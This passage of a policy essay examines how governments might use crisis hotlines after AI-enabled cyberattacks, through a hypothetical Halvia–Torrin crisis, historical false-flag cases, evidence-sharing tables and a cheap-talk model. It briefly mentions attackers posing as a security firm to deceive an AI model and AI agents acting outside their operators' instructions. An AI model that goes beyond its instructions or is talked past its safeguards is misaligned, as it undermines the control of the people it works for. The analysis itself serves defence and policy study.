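*Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime* (Huang, 2026) describes how people handled such uncertainty in an exercise in Singapore in October 2025. Officials, infrastructure operators, companies and academics worked through a series of AI-enabled attacks that began in one company and spread to essential services. They concentrated on containing the damage and treated naming a culprit as a policy choice. They thought faster attacks left them less certain by the time they had to decide whether to escalate, and they worried about attackers who copy another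 group's methods. Huang recommends letting governments share information early without automatically declaring an emergency or going public. A tabletop exercise shows only how people think they would behave, and these participants were not facing a rival's navy, but their focus on containment suits a crisis channel.

However, an agent that runs on a commercial AI model leaves records with the model's provider. The provider may know which account was used, how the customer paid and where the connections came from. It may also have the operator's instructions in ordinary language, which, unlike a keyboard setting, could show whether anybody asked for the attack. Finding the account could take only hours, although Anthropic needed ten days to map the whole of GTG-1002 from such records. In 2026 OpenAI traced an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to its own agents.

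AI providers' records have gaps. An attacker can run a freely downloadable model on rented or stolen computers, so that no provider has logs. Someone may have opened the account with a stolen identity, so that the logs point to an innocent customer. The provider may be in a third country and unwilling to give a foreign government its customers' data without a court order. An account also belongs to a person or a company, so identifying its owner doesn't settle which state is responsible. AI will probably make it harder to recognise known groups, but it will sometimes make it easier to find the customer behind an attack, even one not previously known. In the first day of a crisis, finding the customer is more useful than recognising the group, provided that somebody knows which company to ask.

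### Halvia's first hour, day and week

By 02:30 Halvia's technicians have a list of failures, copies of the malicious files and six server addresses in Torrin. They know nothing about who rented the servers. They can send a first message to Torrin's emergency response team at once, and the government can repeat it over the defence link at 03:25:

> Since 02:10 our time, malicious software has disabled systems at four ports and one electricity company. It takes commands from the six servers listed here, which appear to be in Torrin. We do not know who controls them and are not accusing your government. Please confirm receipt, preserve the servers' records and disconnect the servers.

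The message contains four of the five statements, and every sentence in it is true at 02:30. It omits the code that resembles a military tool. Halvia's cabinet should hear about the code at 03:00, with the words "low confidence" attached.

During the first day, Halvia can learn more about the machines used in the attack and perhaps something about the people behind them. If Torrin cooperates, its hosting company can disclose who rented the servers and where the customer logged in from, though the name may be false. Halvia's analysts can compare the whole program, rather than a fragment, with the old tool and check whether the shared code was ever published, in which case anyone could have copied it. If the program was calling a commercial AI model, they can ask the provider to preserve the account's records. By evening, Halvia might have moderate confidence that one customer controlled all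 six servers, but it should still have low confidence in any judgement about Torrin's government. It can share both assessments with Torrin.

The rest of the week depends mostly on what the provider finds. If the account belongs to a security firm in Torrin that was testing an agent on a mock network, Halvia could say with fairly high confidence who ran the agent and that nobody told it to attack a port. Torrin's government would probably not be legally responsible for the first hour, though it would have to explain anything it failed to do after the notice arrived. If the firm was working for Torrin's military intelligence, lawyers would argue over how closely the military controlled the work. If a military unit ran the agent, Torrin would probably be responsible even if no one ordered the attack, because a state is legally responsible for what its own organs do.

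If the attacker ran the model privately, Halvia might have little more than the servers, the code and its suspicions at the end of the week. To accuse Torrin on the seventh day, ministers would have to move more than three times as fast as the FBI did in the Sony case, and the FBI reportedly already had monitors in place.

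## False flags and mistaken blame

Halvia's first message to Torrin leaves out the code that resembles a Torrin military tool. That caution is sensible, because similar clues have misled governments before. Attackers planted some of these clues to make an operation look like someone else's work, which is called a false flag, while others pointed to the wrong culprit by chance.

A misleading clue can do damage in three ways. A government may accuse the wrong party, an innocent government may deny involvement and not be believed, or a third party may forge evidence to set two rivals against each other. A hotline call could make some of these failures worse.

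### Accusing the wrong party

In early February 1998, analysts at a US Air Force monitoring centre in Texas saw somebody breaking into unclassified military networks through a flaw many administrators had neglected to fix. At the time, the United States was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had barred weapons inspectors from several sites. Some of the intruders' traffic ran through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq, according to declassified files described by the National Security Archive (2023). John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

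The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California and a teenager in Israel who was coaching them. Investigators on the case, which the FBI called Solar Sunrise, sought nine court orders to trace the intruders through internet providers, and steered them towards worthless files so that the tracing could continue. *Items proposed for dissemination to the NSC* (1998), a memo by FBI director Freeh, records that agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February, 22 days after the Air Force alerted the bureau, and that both confessed. Nobody had tried to frame Iraq. The intruders' connections had also passed through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, but only the route through the Emirates suggested Iraq, which the United States was preparing to bomb.

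A call to Baghdad in the first week would probably have done harm. Washington would have asked whether Iraq was breaking into Pentagon computers, and Iraq would have truthfully said no, but American officials had little reason to believe a government that was obstructing inspectors. Asking would also have alerted Iraq, just before a possible war, that someone was inside the networks the Pentagon used for logistics. A call to the Emirates to ask that the provider preserve its records would have been more useful. It would have accused nobody and might have shortened the search.

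French ministers made a similar mistake in 2015, but in their case the attacker had planted the clue. On the evening of 8 April, all 12 channels of the television network TV5Monde went off air. A group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate posted threats on the network's web pages in the name of Islamic State, a few months after the Charlie Hebdo killings in Paris. The next day the interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, spoke of "determined terrorists", according to DW's *French TV channel hit by hackers claiming 'IS' ties* (2015). Mediapart's *Islamic State hackers knock out French TV network* reports that the culture minister called the network a victim of an "obvious terrorist act".

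Two months later a judicial source told reporters that the inquiry was focusing on Russian hackers (AFP, *France TV cyberattack probe focused on 'Russian hackers'*, 2015). One good piece of evidence was that the Cyber Caliphate's website sat in the same block of internet addresses as servers used by APT28, which the security company FireEye suspected of working with the Russian government. The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015) also mentions a Cyrillic keyboard and Moscow working hours, but these are weaker clues because an impostor could fake them about as easily as jihadist slogans. Russia denied involvement. France formally blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, on 29 April 2025 (French Foreign Ministry, *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service*, 2025).

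On the first night, France had nobody useful to ask who was responsible. Islamic State had no crisis channel, and the disguise drew attention away from the government that did have one. France was already fighting Islamic State in Iraq, so a mistaken accusation did it little harm and provoked no protest that might have exposed the mistake. A technical call to the Netherlands could have helped, because the attackers had also targeted a Dutch company that supplied the studio's cameras.

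By June, Moscow would have answered a call with the same denial that Russia gave in public. TV5Monde's director-general, Yves Bigot, doubted that investigators would ever learn who had ordered the attack. In the BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'*, Bigot says the French cyber agency had already told him to say only that the messages claimed to be from Islamic State, advice that would suit any hotline.

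### A true denial that nobody believes

An innocent government has more trouble clearing its name when the tools really are its own. In October 2019 the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an advisory about Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia (NSA, 2019). Turla had broken into an Iranian hacking group's systems and taken its tools, its lists of victims and the passwords for its servers. It then used the Iranian tools against its own targets, and sometimes sent commands through the Iranians' control servers. According to the advisory, the Iranian group was almost certainly unaware of this. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* describes it as apparently the first public case of one state-backed group hijacking a rival state's attack network.

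Turla also searched more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates, for back doors the Iranians had left. The British NCSC's press release, *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack*, reports attacks on more than 35 countries, which seems to count searches as attacks. It adds that the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims.

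If Kuwaiti officials had found one of these tools in a ministry and called Iran to demand that it stop, Iran would have truthfully denied running the operation. But Kuwait's technicians could have seen an Iranian tool receiving commands from an Iranian server. Iran could hardly have opened that server to prove its innocence, because its own operators had been using it to spy on others. In some networks, they had broken in first and Turla had followed. The call would probably have left Kuwait more certain, wrongly, that Iran was running the operation.

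If Kuwait had sent only a list of times and addresses, without an accusation, Iranian technicians might have noticed connections they did not recognise. They would have had a reason to lock Turla out but almost none to tell Kuwait what they had found, so Kuwait might have seen the intrusion stop without learning why.

Turla does not seem to have set out to frame Iran. The advisory says the group was pursuing its own intelligence needs, and the false trail may have been a convenient by-product. Investigators established that the tools were very likely Iranian only after Britain had published two advisories on Turla's use of them, in late 2017 and early 2018.

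### A third party between two rivals

Olympic Destroyer is the closest of these cases to a deliberate provocation. On 9 February 2018, the malware disrupted the internet, broadcasts and ticketing at the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kim Jong Un's sister and the American vice-president, Mike Pence, both attended, according to Business Standard's *Cyber attack hits Olympics*. Researchers soon found code in it resembling that of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and of Chinese groups.

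The most persuasive clue was a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the programs they build, listing the components used. The record in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both. But analysts at Kaspersky found that the record described software built with tools from the 1990s, while the wiper contained code that only a 2010 version of those tools produces. Somebody must have copied the record from the Lazarus program. The analysts also found another version of the wiper, apparently built within hours of the attack, with a genuine record. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake one.

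Kaspersky's analysts had spotted the match on 13 February but did not publish it, because it seemed too good to be true. On 8 March they published their finding that it was forged. By then anonymous American officials had told the Washington Post that the GRU was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses as cover (SiliconANGLE, *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking*, 2018). No government formally blamed the GRU until 19 October 2020, when Britain did so and said it had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers (UK government, *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, 2020). The same day, American prosecutors announced charges against six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 and accused two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer. None of the charges had gone to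 trial.

The forgery could have led to sanctions or war if Washington had wrongly blamed North Korea, according to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018). The motives for it are unclear, and Kaspersky's analysts thought they were impossible to understand completely. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) says the attackers were striking at the Games after Russian athletes lost the right to compete under their own flag. That would explain why they disguised themselves, but it would not require a war in Korea. On this evidence, the GRU was probably trying to hide and was willing to accept the risk to North Korea as a side effect.

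If Seoul or Washington had called Pyongyang that week about the Lazarus code, North Korea could only have denied involvement. Few in Washington would have believed the denial, since the White House had blamed North Korea for WannaCry less than two months earlier. The accusation might also have spoiled a rare high-level visit. Calling Moscow would have been equally fruitless, because Russia had already rejected allegations of hacking the Games before they opened. The organisers confirmed the attack two days later but refused to name a source, so they had no accusation to withdraw. Their spokesman, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Winter Olympics confirms opening ceremony cyberattack*, said they had agreed with the International Olympic Committee not to name one.

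A hotline would probably be more useful in a true provocation, especially if the third party attacked both rivals. Suppose someone who wants a war between Halvia and Torrin also stops Torrin's railways, using code that resembles one of Halvia's tools. Halvia calls about its ports, and Torrin replies that its trains have stopped and that Halvia is to blame. Halvia's ministers know they ordered no such attack. If the trains really have stopped, somebody is probably forging evidence against Halvia, and the same forger may have planted the evidence against Torrin. Torrin's ministers can reason the same way.

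Each government can make this inference because it knows its own conduct better than any outside investigator can. But a guilty Torrin could also claim to be a victim, as Russia did in 2016, although a stopped railway is easier to confirm from abroad than a denial. The inference is also weaker if Halvia runs AI agents that might have acted outside their instructions, because its ministers would be less sure of their own innocence.

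It also depends on the two governments comparing the clues that incriminate each other. Once Torrin reports that it has been attacked too, Halvia has a good reason to mention the code it left out of its first message.

### How long a deception has to last

Many officials think false flags rarely survive scrutiny. Paul Chichester, the British agency's director of operations, said in the Turla press release that the agency's capabilities "will ultimately identify" hackers who mask their identity. The opposing view is that a deception only has to last until somebody acts on it. The table shows how long the false leads lasted in the three cases with a clear starting date.

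| Case | False lead | First known doubt | Government identifies the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | About a week (DVIDS) | 22 days, when the FBI searched the homes (Freeh) |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Islamic State | 62 days at most (AFP) | Ten years, in a formal French accusation (French Foreign Ministry) |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea and China | 4 days, unpublished (Kaspersky) | 983 days, in formal accusations (UK government) |

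The figure of about a week for Solar Sunrise comes from Hamre. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, an article from the Pentagon's media service, DVIDS, he recalls that officials were by then convinced they were probably dealing with hackers, though the overseas connections left some doubt.

Investigators eventually saw through all of these cases, which supports Chichester in one respect. But a forgery that fooled everyone would be recorded as the work of the state the forger framed, so nobody knows how many there are. Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, went to the other extreme and told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*). That seems too gloomy, since his company announced the same day that it had exposed a forgery.

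The two views mostly disagree about how quickly governments act. Let *S* be how long a false lead lasts and *D*, as before, the time before the victim commits to a response. A provocation works if *S* is longer than *D*. When governments took months to impose sanctions, a false lead that lasted a week or two did little harm. But Halvia's cabinet meets 50 minutes after the first machine locks, and every false lead in the table would have outlasted that meeting. In 1998 the president heard that Iraq was suspected before he heard the doubts. In 2015 French ministers blamed terrorists within a day. Neither error seems to have led to military action, but both false leads reached people with the power to order it.

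A government that only wants to conceal its role has to keep others from confidently naming it, but does not have to make them believe a particular lie. Olympic Destroyer resembled the work of several groups, which may have been an attempt to dilute the evidence and confuse researchers, according to Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*. Even after exposing the forgery, Kaspersky called the attacker's identity "an open question" in *The Olympic False Flag*. Such confusion can last for years, but it is less likely than a convincing forgery to start a war, because a confused cabinet has no obvious target.

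A hotline cannot do much to shorten *S*. Even in the fastest case, Kaspersky's specialists had access to an infected server and still had only a suspicion after four days. Halvia's call takes about three hours. The call's main value against a false flag is to give ministers a reason to lengthen *D* for anything they cannot undo. Waiting two hours would give Torrin time to report that its own railways had stopped, but it would not expose a careful forgery. If the decision to counter-attack depends on the code, Halvia should delay the attack for days.

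### Cheaper imitation

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives mostly indirect evidence that AI makes imitation easier. A convincing disguise takes labour, and AI did most of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign. But that group's operators posed as a security firm to deceive the AI model, not the victims. The concern about copied methods in Singapore's 2025 exercise is not an actual case of AI-assisted imitation either.

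Turla needed long access to another group's systems. Olympic Destroyer's developers needed to know about an obscure technical record, and then forgot to forge it when they were rushed. AI could supply some of that knowledge and would not make mistakes from fatigue. It could also help defenders find inconsistencies sooner by comparing a suspicious program with thousands of others. It is not clear which side gains more, but the attacker can prepare the forgery in advance, while the defender has to start after the attack.

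Easier imitation would weaken evidence even when nobody has forged anything. Suppose Halvia's ministers, before considering the code, think there is a 20 percent chance that Torrin's government is responsible for an attack. If Torrin did attack, there is a 60 percent chance that the code would resemble its old tool. While imitation is difficult, the chance of such a resemblance in someone else's attack might be 5 percent, and finding one would raise the ministers' estimate to 75 percent. If imitation becomes common and that chance rises to 30 percent, finding one would raise the estimate only to 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but more imitation would still weaken the evidence with any others.

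That should make Halvia slower to accuse Torrin wrongly. Unfortunately, this also helps Torrin if it is guilty, because its military could use its own tool and its diplomats could call the resemblance a forgery.

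## Checking denials and assurances

Torrin's answer reaches Halvia at 05:15. It says that the government did not order the attack and has disconnected the six servers. Halvia has to decide whether Torrin's government sent the message and whether it is true. Good equipment can mostly establish who sent the message but not whether it is true, because Torrin would send its denial from the proper office over the proper line even if it had ordered the attack.

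### Whether Torrin sent it

On a dedicated line, an impostor has to get into one of the two offices or break into the link between them. Staff who use the line regularly also learn what ordinary traffic looks like. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) recommends the daily exchanges between the American and Russian risk reduction centres as a model. If the agreed format also requires a running number on every message, a forger needs to know the current one, and the receiver will notice a gap if someone has blocked a message.

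Encryption is the strongest check. In one common arrangement, the two offices share a secret key. The sender's device uses the key to scramble the message and compute a short tag, and the receiver's device recomputes the tag with the same key. If the tags match, the message came from a device that holds the key and nobody altered it on the way. The receiver still does not know who typed it or whether that person had the authority to speak for the government.

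Informal contacts usually have none of these protections. When Halvia's engineer rings his counterpart in Torrin at 02:30, he relies on recognising the man's voice. Software can now imitate a voice or a face, and Steins mentions a fake video of Kyiv's mayor and fake video calls with European officials. Someone who wanted a war could imitate the counterpart's voice, ring Halvia's engineer and confess that Torrin's army was behind the attack. An attacker could use the same trick to ask which servers Halvia has found.

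Steins wants hotline devices to verify the sender by fingerprint, iris or voice. Of the methods he compares, he rates iris scans as the most secure and voice recognition as the most open to misuse. Technicians can more simply hang up and call back on the number in the directory. That takes a minute, but it works only if the directory is up to date.

### What CATALINK adds

CATALINK, a proposed hotline meant to keep working even during a nuclear war, grew out of workshops at Stanford in 2019. *Last Chance* (2020), a report by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, describes the design. Each leader would have a small computer, called the Puck, used only to send short messages. The messages would travel over whatever network was still available, from commercial fibre to radio relays on ships.

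CATALINK's main contribution is to address distrust of the equipment itself. A government may refuse to use a hotline if it suspects that its rival has hidden a back door in it. CATALINK's designers would publish everything down to the layout of the processor, so that any government could inspect the design or, if it trusted nobody else's factory, make its own chips. Officials would exchange cryptographic keys in person before any crisis. Each sender could choose its own encryption method rather than accept an American standard. Users would log in with a password and a physical security key.

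The designers also propose messages that both governments translate and agree on in advance, including distress codes an operator could use to warn that the system was compromised. The sender would get a receipt only once the other device had decrypted the message. If both operators were ready, writing, sending, translating and reading a message would take about ten minutes.

Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google who suggested the idea, thinks a cheap variant could serve officials who need to talk securely to partners they do not fully trust. This description fits the emergency response teams of Halvia and Torrin fairly well. The Institute for Security and Technology, which now runs the project, has produced a video blueprint with money from the Swiss and German foreign ministries. The institute mentions the ministries as funders, not as users.

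### What a denial is worth

A denial is easy to send, so nearly every accused government sends one. Suppose Halvia's ministers think there is an even chance that Torrin ordered the attack. Suppose also that 95 percent of guilty governments and all innocent ones would deny responsibility. In 100 guilty cases and 100 innocent ones, Halvia would receive 195 denials, 95 of them false. A denial therefore lowers the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 95/195, or about 49 percent.

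Now suppose Torrin shares the logs of the six servers, and that 60 percent of innocent governments would do this but only 10 percent of guilty ones. Halvia would receive logs in 70 of the 200 cases, ten of them from guilty governments. The probability that Torrin is guilty therefore falls to 10/70, about 14 percent.

These numbers are invented. As with an unanswered call, only the ratio between the two percentages matters, so logs would be just as persuasive if 6 percent of innocent governments and 1 percent of guilty ones would share them. Halvia should therefore ask for something a guilty Torrin would find hard to supply. If half of all guilty governments could produce convincing fake logs, receiving logs would lower the estimate only to 45 percent.

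Under the same assumptions, an innocent government that refuses to send its logs looks more suspicious. Forty of the 100 innocent governments and 90 of the 100 guilty ones would send no logs, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt to 90/130, or about 69 percent. Iran would have been in this position while Turla was using its servers, because it could not open them without exposing its own spying.

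### The evidence Torrin could offer

Every kind of evidence costs the sender some secrecy, and a determined government could fake all of them.

| Evidence | What it could show | What Torrin gives away | How a guilty Torrin could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Who connected to the servers, and when | Other customers' traffic and the extent of Torrin's monitoring | Edit the files |
| Suspension of the activity | The commands have stopped | Its ability to stop them | Pause, then resume from another country |
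| Seizure of servers | Nobody is using those machines any more | Any spying that Torrin runs through the same company | Seize decoys, or wipe the disks first |
| Arrests | Torrin treats the attack as a crime | Informants and surveillance methods | Arrest minor figures and release them later |
| Joint forensics | What the machines did, as experts from both countries see it | Its network layout, weaknesses and tools | Prepare a clean machine before the visitors arrive |
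| An AI model provider's records | What the operator told the agent to do | Customers' private data and perhaps official accounts | Use a stolen account, or order a domestic provider to alter the records |

Logs are easy to edit, but Halvia can test them. Its own machines recorded when each command arrived, so it can leave those times out of its messages and check whether Torrin's logs match. That would expose an invented log, but not a real one in which someone had changed only the address the customer logged in from. To detect that change, Halvia would need a record that Torrin cannot edit, for instance from a foreign internet company that carried the traffic.

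A model provider in a third country has the same advantage. The value of joint forensics depends on who chooses the machines. Torrin has little time to clean a server if Halvia's experts can name it and have an image of its disk within the hour, but if they have to wait a week for visas, they will probably see only what Torrin wants them to see.

Several pieces of evidence are better than one only if a forger would have to fake them separately. If Halvia received logs from Torrin and equally persuasive records from a foreign provider, and nobody could have forged both, the probability of guilt would fall from about 14 percent to about 3 percent (odds of 1 to 6 and 1 to 36). If one ministry in Torrin supplied both the logs and the disk image, the same team could have doctored them, and the estimate might stay near 14 percent.

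### Estonia's request in 2007

In April 2007, Estonian authorities moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Russian speakers rioted, and attackers began flooding Estonian websites with traffic. The attacks became better coordinated on 4 May and peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates the defeat of Nazi Germany.

On 10 May Estonian prosecutors asked their Russian counterparts to help find attackers who seemed to be in Russia. The two countries had a legal assistance treaty, but a refusal arrived on 28 June, 49 days later, according to The Baltic Times' *Cyber attacks lead to war of words* (2007). In July the Russian embassy said that Moscow had not withheld help. It said that Estonia had worded the request badly, because the treaty did not cover searches for people's whereabouts, and that Russia had invited a new request. Estonia's prosecutors saw this as unwillingness to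 cooperate. Small Wars Journal reports a blunter answer, that Russian police "do not identify IP addresses".

Estonia asked for roughly what Halvia needs, and Russia supplied nothing on the list above. This refusal is some evidence that Russia sent the attackers, but an innocent government on such bad terms with Estonia might also have refused, particularly if the attackers were patriotic volunteers whom many Russians admired. It is stronger evidence that Moscow did not want to catch them.

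Later information did not settle whether the Russian government was behind the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Konstantin Goloskokov, an activist in the pro-Kremlin youth movement Nashi, claimed that he had led the attacks, according to The Moscow Times' *Nashi Activist Says He Led Estonia Cyberattacks*. His claim is consistent with the government having had no involvement, but also with it preferring to use volunteers. Small Wars Journal says later analysis found no evidence that Nashi had conspired with the government. CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, an entry in a database run by a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, also reports no evidence linking the Kremlin to the campaign, though it considers the attacks too well coordinated for one hacker.

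Halvia asked Torrin to preserve records and disconnect machines, not to find anybody. Torrin could still refuse, but it could not use the embassy's excuse.

### The REvil arrests of January 2022

REvil was a ransomware gang whose members worked largely from Russia. In July 2021 it attacked customers of Kaseya, an American software company, and locked systems at about 1,500 organisations. Presidents Biden and Putin had set up a group of experts on ransomware the month before. American officials used the group to give Russia information about people there who had attacked critical infrastructure. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, a Russian account, says that by September the two countries had also revived a dormant treaty on legal assistance and that American material made action against REvil possible.

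On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's security service, arrested 14 people and searched more than two dozen addresses. It seized 426 million roubles, large sums in dollars and euros, and 20 expensive cars. It claimed to have identified every member of REvil and eliminated the group's infrastructure, according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*.

In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an official said one of those arrested was responsible for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast. The official credited the channel and said Washington expected Russia to prosecute. But Krebs on Security's *At Request of U.S., Russia Rounds Up 14 REvil Ransomware Affiliates* (2022) reports that many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to reduce tension over the 100,000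 Russian troops on Ukraine's border.

Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the expert group stopped meeting. By May the case had stalled. Russian prosecutors could accuse the suspects only of using card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States, and a defence lawyer suggested releasing them to work for the Russian security services against Ukrainian hackers. Russian officials blamed Washington for not sending evidence. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy expert in Moscow, told CyberScoop that this might look like an excuse but was unsurprising because the victims were abroad (*REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports*, 2022).

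Eight of the 14 came to trial. In October 2024 a military court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years for hacking and money laundering, as Greig reports in *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The other four received five-year sentences for card fraud in June 2025 but were released the same day because of time already spent in custody. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that the card fraud case was unrelated to the ransomware attacks.

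In spring 2026 German police named another man, Daniil Shchukin, as REvil's leader. He is not one of the eight men Russia tried, and Jacobs's *German police identify REvil and GandCrab mastermind now living in Russia* places him in Krasnodar, in southern Russia. If the police are right, the FSB either missed the leader or left him alone when it claimed to have found everyone.

The arrests were genuine, since some of the men spent more than three years in custody. They showed that Russia could find hackers on its territory within months of an American request, which makes any later failure to find them look more like a choice. But an arrest mostly signals that evidence will follow, and the United States held the evidence about American victims when the channel closed.

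Washington may also have had reasons to withhold evidence. Jacobs writes that the FBI had broken into REvil's systems before the Kaseya attack and kept this secret to protect its investigation. Giving Russia evidence from that access would have exposed the FBI's methods. There is no public proof that this is why Moscow received so little, but Halvia would face the same choice between sharing evidence and protecting its methods if it wanted Torrin to convict anybody.

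An arrest can also leave a suspect's identity in doubt. *Armenia Detains Russian Tourist on U.S. Warrant for REvil Hacker* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Armenia detained a man named Aleksandr Ermakov on 28 June 2026. His lawyers say that the United States wants a different Aleksandr Ermakov, who is serving a sentence in Russia that bars him from leaving the country. The two men have different patronymics (middle names taken from the father's name), but the American sanctions list omits the patronymic. The lawyers may be wrong, but they say nobody has produced fingerprints or full passport data that would settle the question.

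### Why "we stopped it" is easier to prove than "we did not order it"

Halvia can check one of the two claims in Torrin's message without Torrin's help. If Torrin has disconnected the servers, Halvia's machines will stop receiving commands from them. The technicians also have to watch for commands from other addresses and for new infections, because an AI agent already inside the ports might carry on without instructions. After an hour or two without any of this activity, they could tell the ministers with some confidence that the attack had stopped.

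The end of an attack does not show who was in charge, because an innocent government could have disconnected a criminal's servers or a guilty one could have recalled its own operation. Halvia may become more suspicious if everything stops at once. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, noted that the attacks on Estonia ended at a precise time and described them as well coordinated. The timing could have an innocent explanation, such as the attackers having rented computers for a fixed period.

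To prove that nobody gave an order, Torrin would have to rule out everyone who could have given one and every way they could have given it. An order can be a telephone call, or a remark over dinner that a subordinate takes as an instruction. Opening one military unit's files would prove little, since Halvia would assume that the relevant file was elsewhere. Opening every unit's files would expose all of Torrin's secret operations, which no government would do to calm a rival.

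Torrin's ministers may not know the answer either. A prime minister can truthfully say that she gave no order without knowing whether a colonel did. Ministers giving an honest assurance would state whom it covers, for instance by saying that the cabinet and the general staff gave no order and that they are checking with the intelligence services. This sounds weaker than a flat denial, but it is less likely to be proved false two days later.

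If an AI agent carried out the attack, a model provider's records of the operator's instructions would be far better evidence than a minister's word. But they would not rule out that the operator expected the agent to stray from those instructions, which is why a claim of AI malfunction is so hard to check.

Halvia's ministers do not have to resolve any of this before dawn. They had planned the counter-attack to knock out six servers in Torrin. If those servers have stopped sending commands and nothing has replaced them, the counter-attack has no target left, whoever gave the order.

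## Why rivals may not believe each other, and how channels can be used to deceive

Torrin's claim that its government did not order the attack is what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. Halvia can learn very little from a bare denial like this. A model from economics helps show which other statements from a rival Halvia has reason to believe.

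### How much a costless message can convey

The model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studies a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver whose decision affects them both. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on game theory works through the standard case, in which an adviser always wants the president to do slightly more than the president would choose. The same model, with the adviser's bias reversed, describes a government that wants to look slightly less responsible for an incident than it is.

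Let Torrin's responsibility for the attack be a number *t* between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means a foreign criminal rented the servers and the government knew nothing, and 1 means the cabinet ordered the attack. If a ministry tolerated a criminal gang, *t* would fall somewhere in between. Torrin knows *t*. Halvia doesn't, and at first considers every value equally likely. After hearing from Torrin, Halvia estimates *t* and responds in proportion to its estimate. Halvia wants the estimate to equal *t*, while Torrin wants it to equal *t* − *b*, where *b* is Torrin's bias. Each government's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and the number it wanted. Both governments know *b*.

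Torrin can't just report *t*. If Halvia took its reports literally and the bias *b* were 0.1, Torrin would report 0.4 when its responsibility was 0.5. Halvia knows about the bias, so it would add 0.1 back. Torrin would then report 0.3, and so on until its reports were uninformative.

A cruder vocabulary can survive. Suppose Torrin says either "this was mainly us" or "this was not mainly us", and switches between them at some dividing point *c*. A denial tells Halvia that *t* is between 0 and *c*, so its best estimate is the midpoint, *c*/2. An admission puts *t* between *c* and 1, and the best estimate is (1 + *c*)/2. Torrin will keep to this rule only if it doesn't care which message it sends when *t* is exactly *c*. At that point it wants an estimate of *c* − *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates:

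*c* − *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 1/4

Solving for *c* gives *c* = 1/2 + 2*b*. If the bias is 0.1, the dividing point is 0.7, and Halvia estimates Torrin's responsibility at 0.35 after a denial and 0.85 after an admission. If Torrin is exactly 0.7 responsible, it would like Halvia to believe 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both estimates.

With a bias of 0.1, Torrin cannot use a third message, such as "partly us". The same reasoning shows that each range of responsibility has to be 4*b* shorter than the range below it. From the top down, three ranges would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2, but the whole scale is only 1 long. A third message becomes possible only when *b* is below 1/12. When *b* reaches 0.25, the dividing point reaches 1, which leaves no room for an admission, and Halvia learns nothing from any message Torrin sends.

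On a hotline, then, an admission is believable and fairly precise, while a denial is vague, covering everything from complete innocence to 70 percent responsibility. This vagueness hurts an innocent Torrin most, because it cannot distinguish itself from a partly responsible one, and Halvia treats it as about a third responsible. Two possible messages are still much better than none. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses the same example and puts the receiver's average squared error at 37/1200. Without any message it would be 100/1200. Halvia's typical error therefore falls from about 0.29 to about 0.18.

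The lecture also shows that a babbling equilibrium always exists, however small the bias. If Halvia expects to learn nothing from the line, it ignores Torrin's messages, and Torrin then has no reason to choose its words carefully. Two governments with quite compatible interests can be stuck with a useless channel because each expects it to be useless.

Blume and colleagues show that a channel which occasionally garbles messages can carry more information than a perfect one. If some admissions are transmission errors, Halvia reacts a little less severely to all of them, and a guilty government loses less by making one. In the example, garbling 1 message in 126 reduces the average squared error from 37/1200 to 36/1200, too small a gain to justify making a channel less reliable. But when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, a noisy channel can carry some information where a perfect one carries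 none. An impartial mediator could deliberately produce the same effect by sometimes altering or withholding what one government tells the other.

### What a guilty government wants the victim to think

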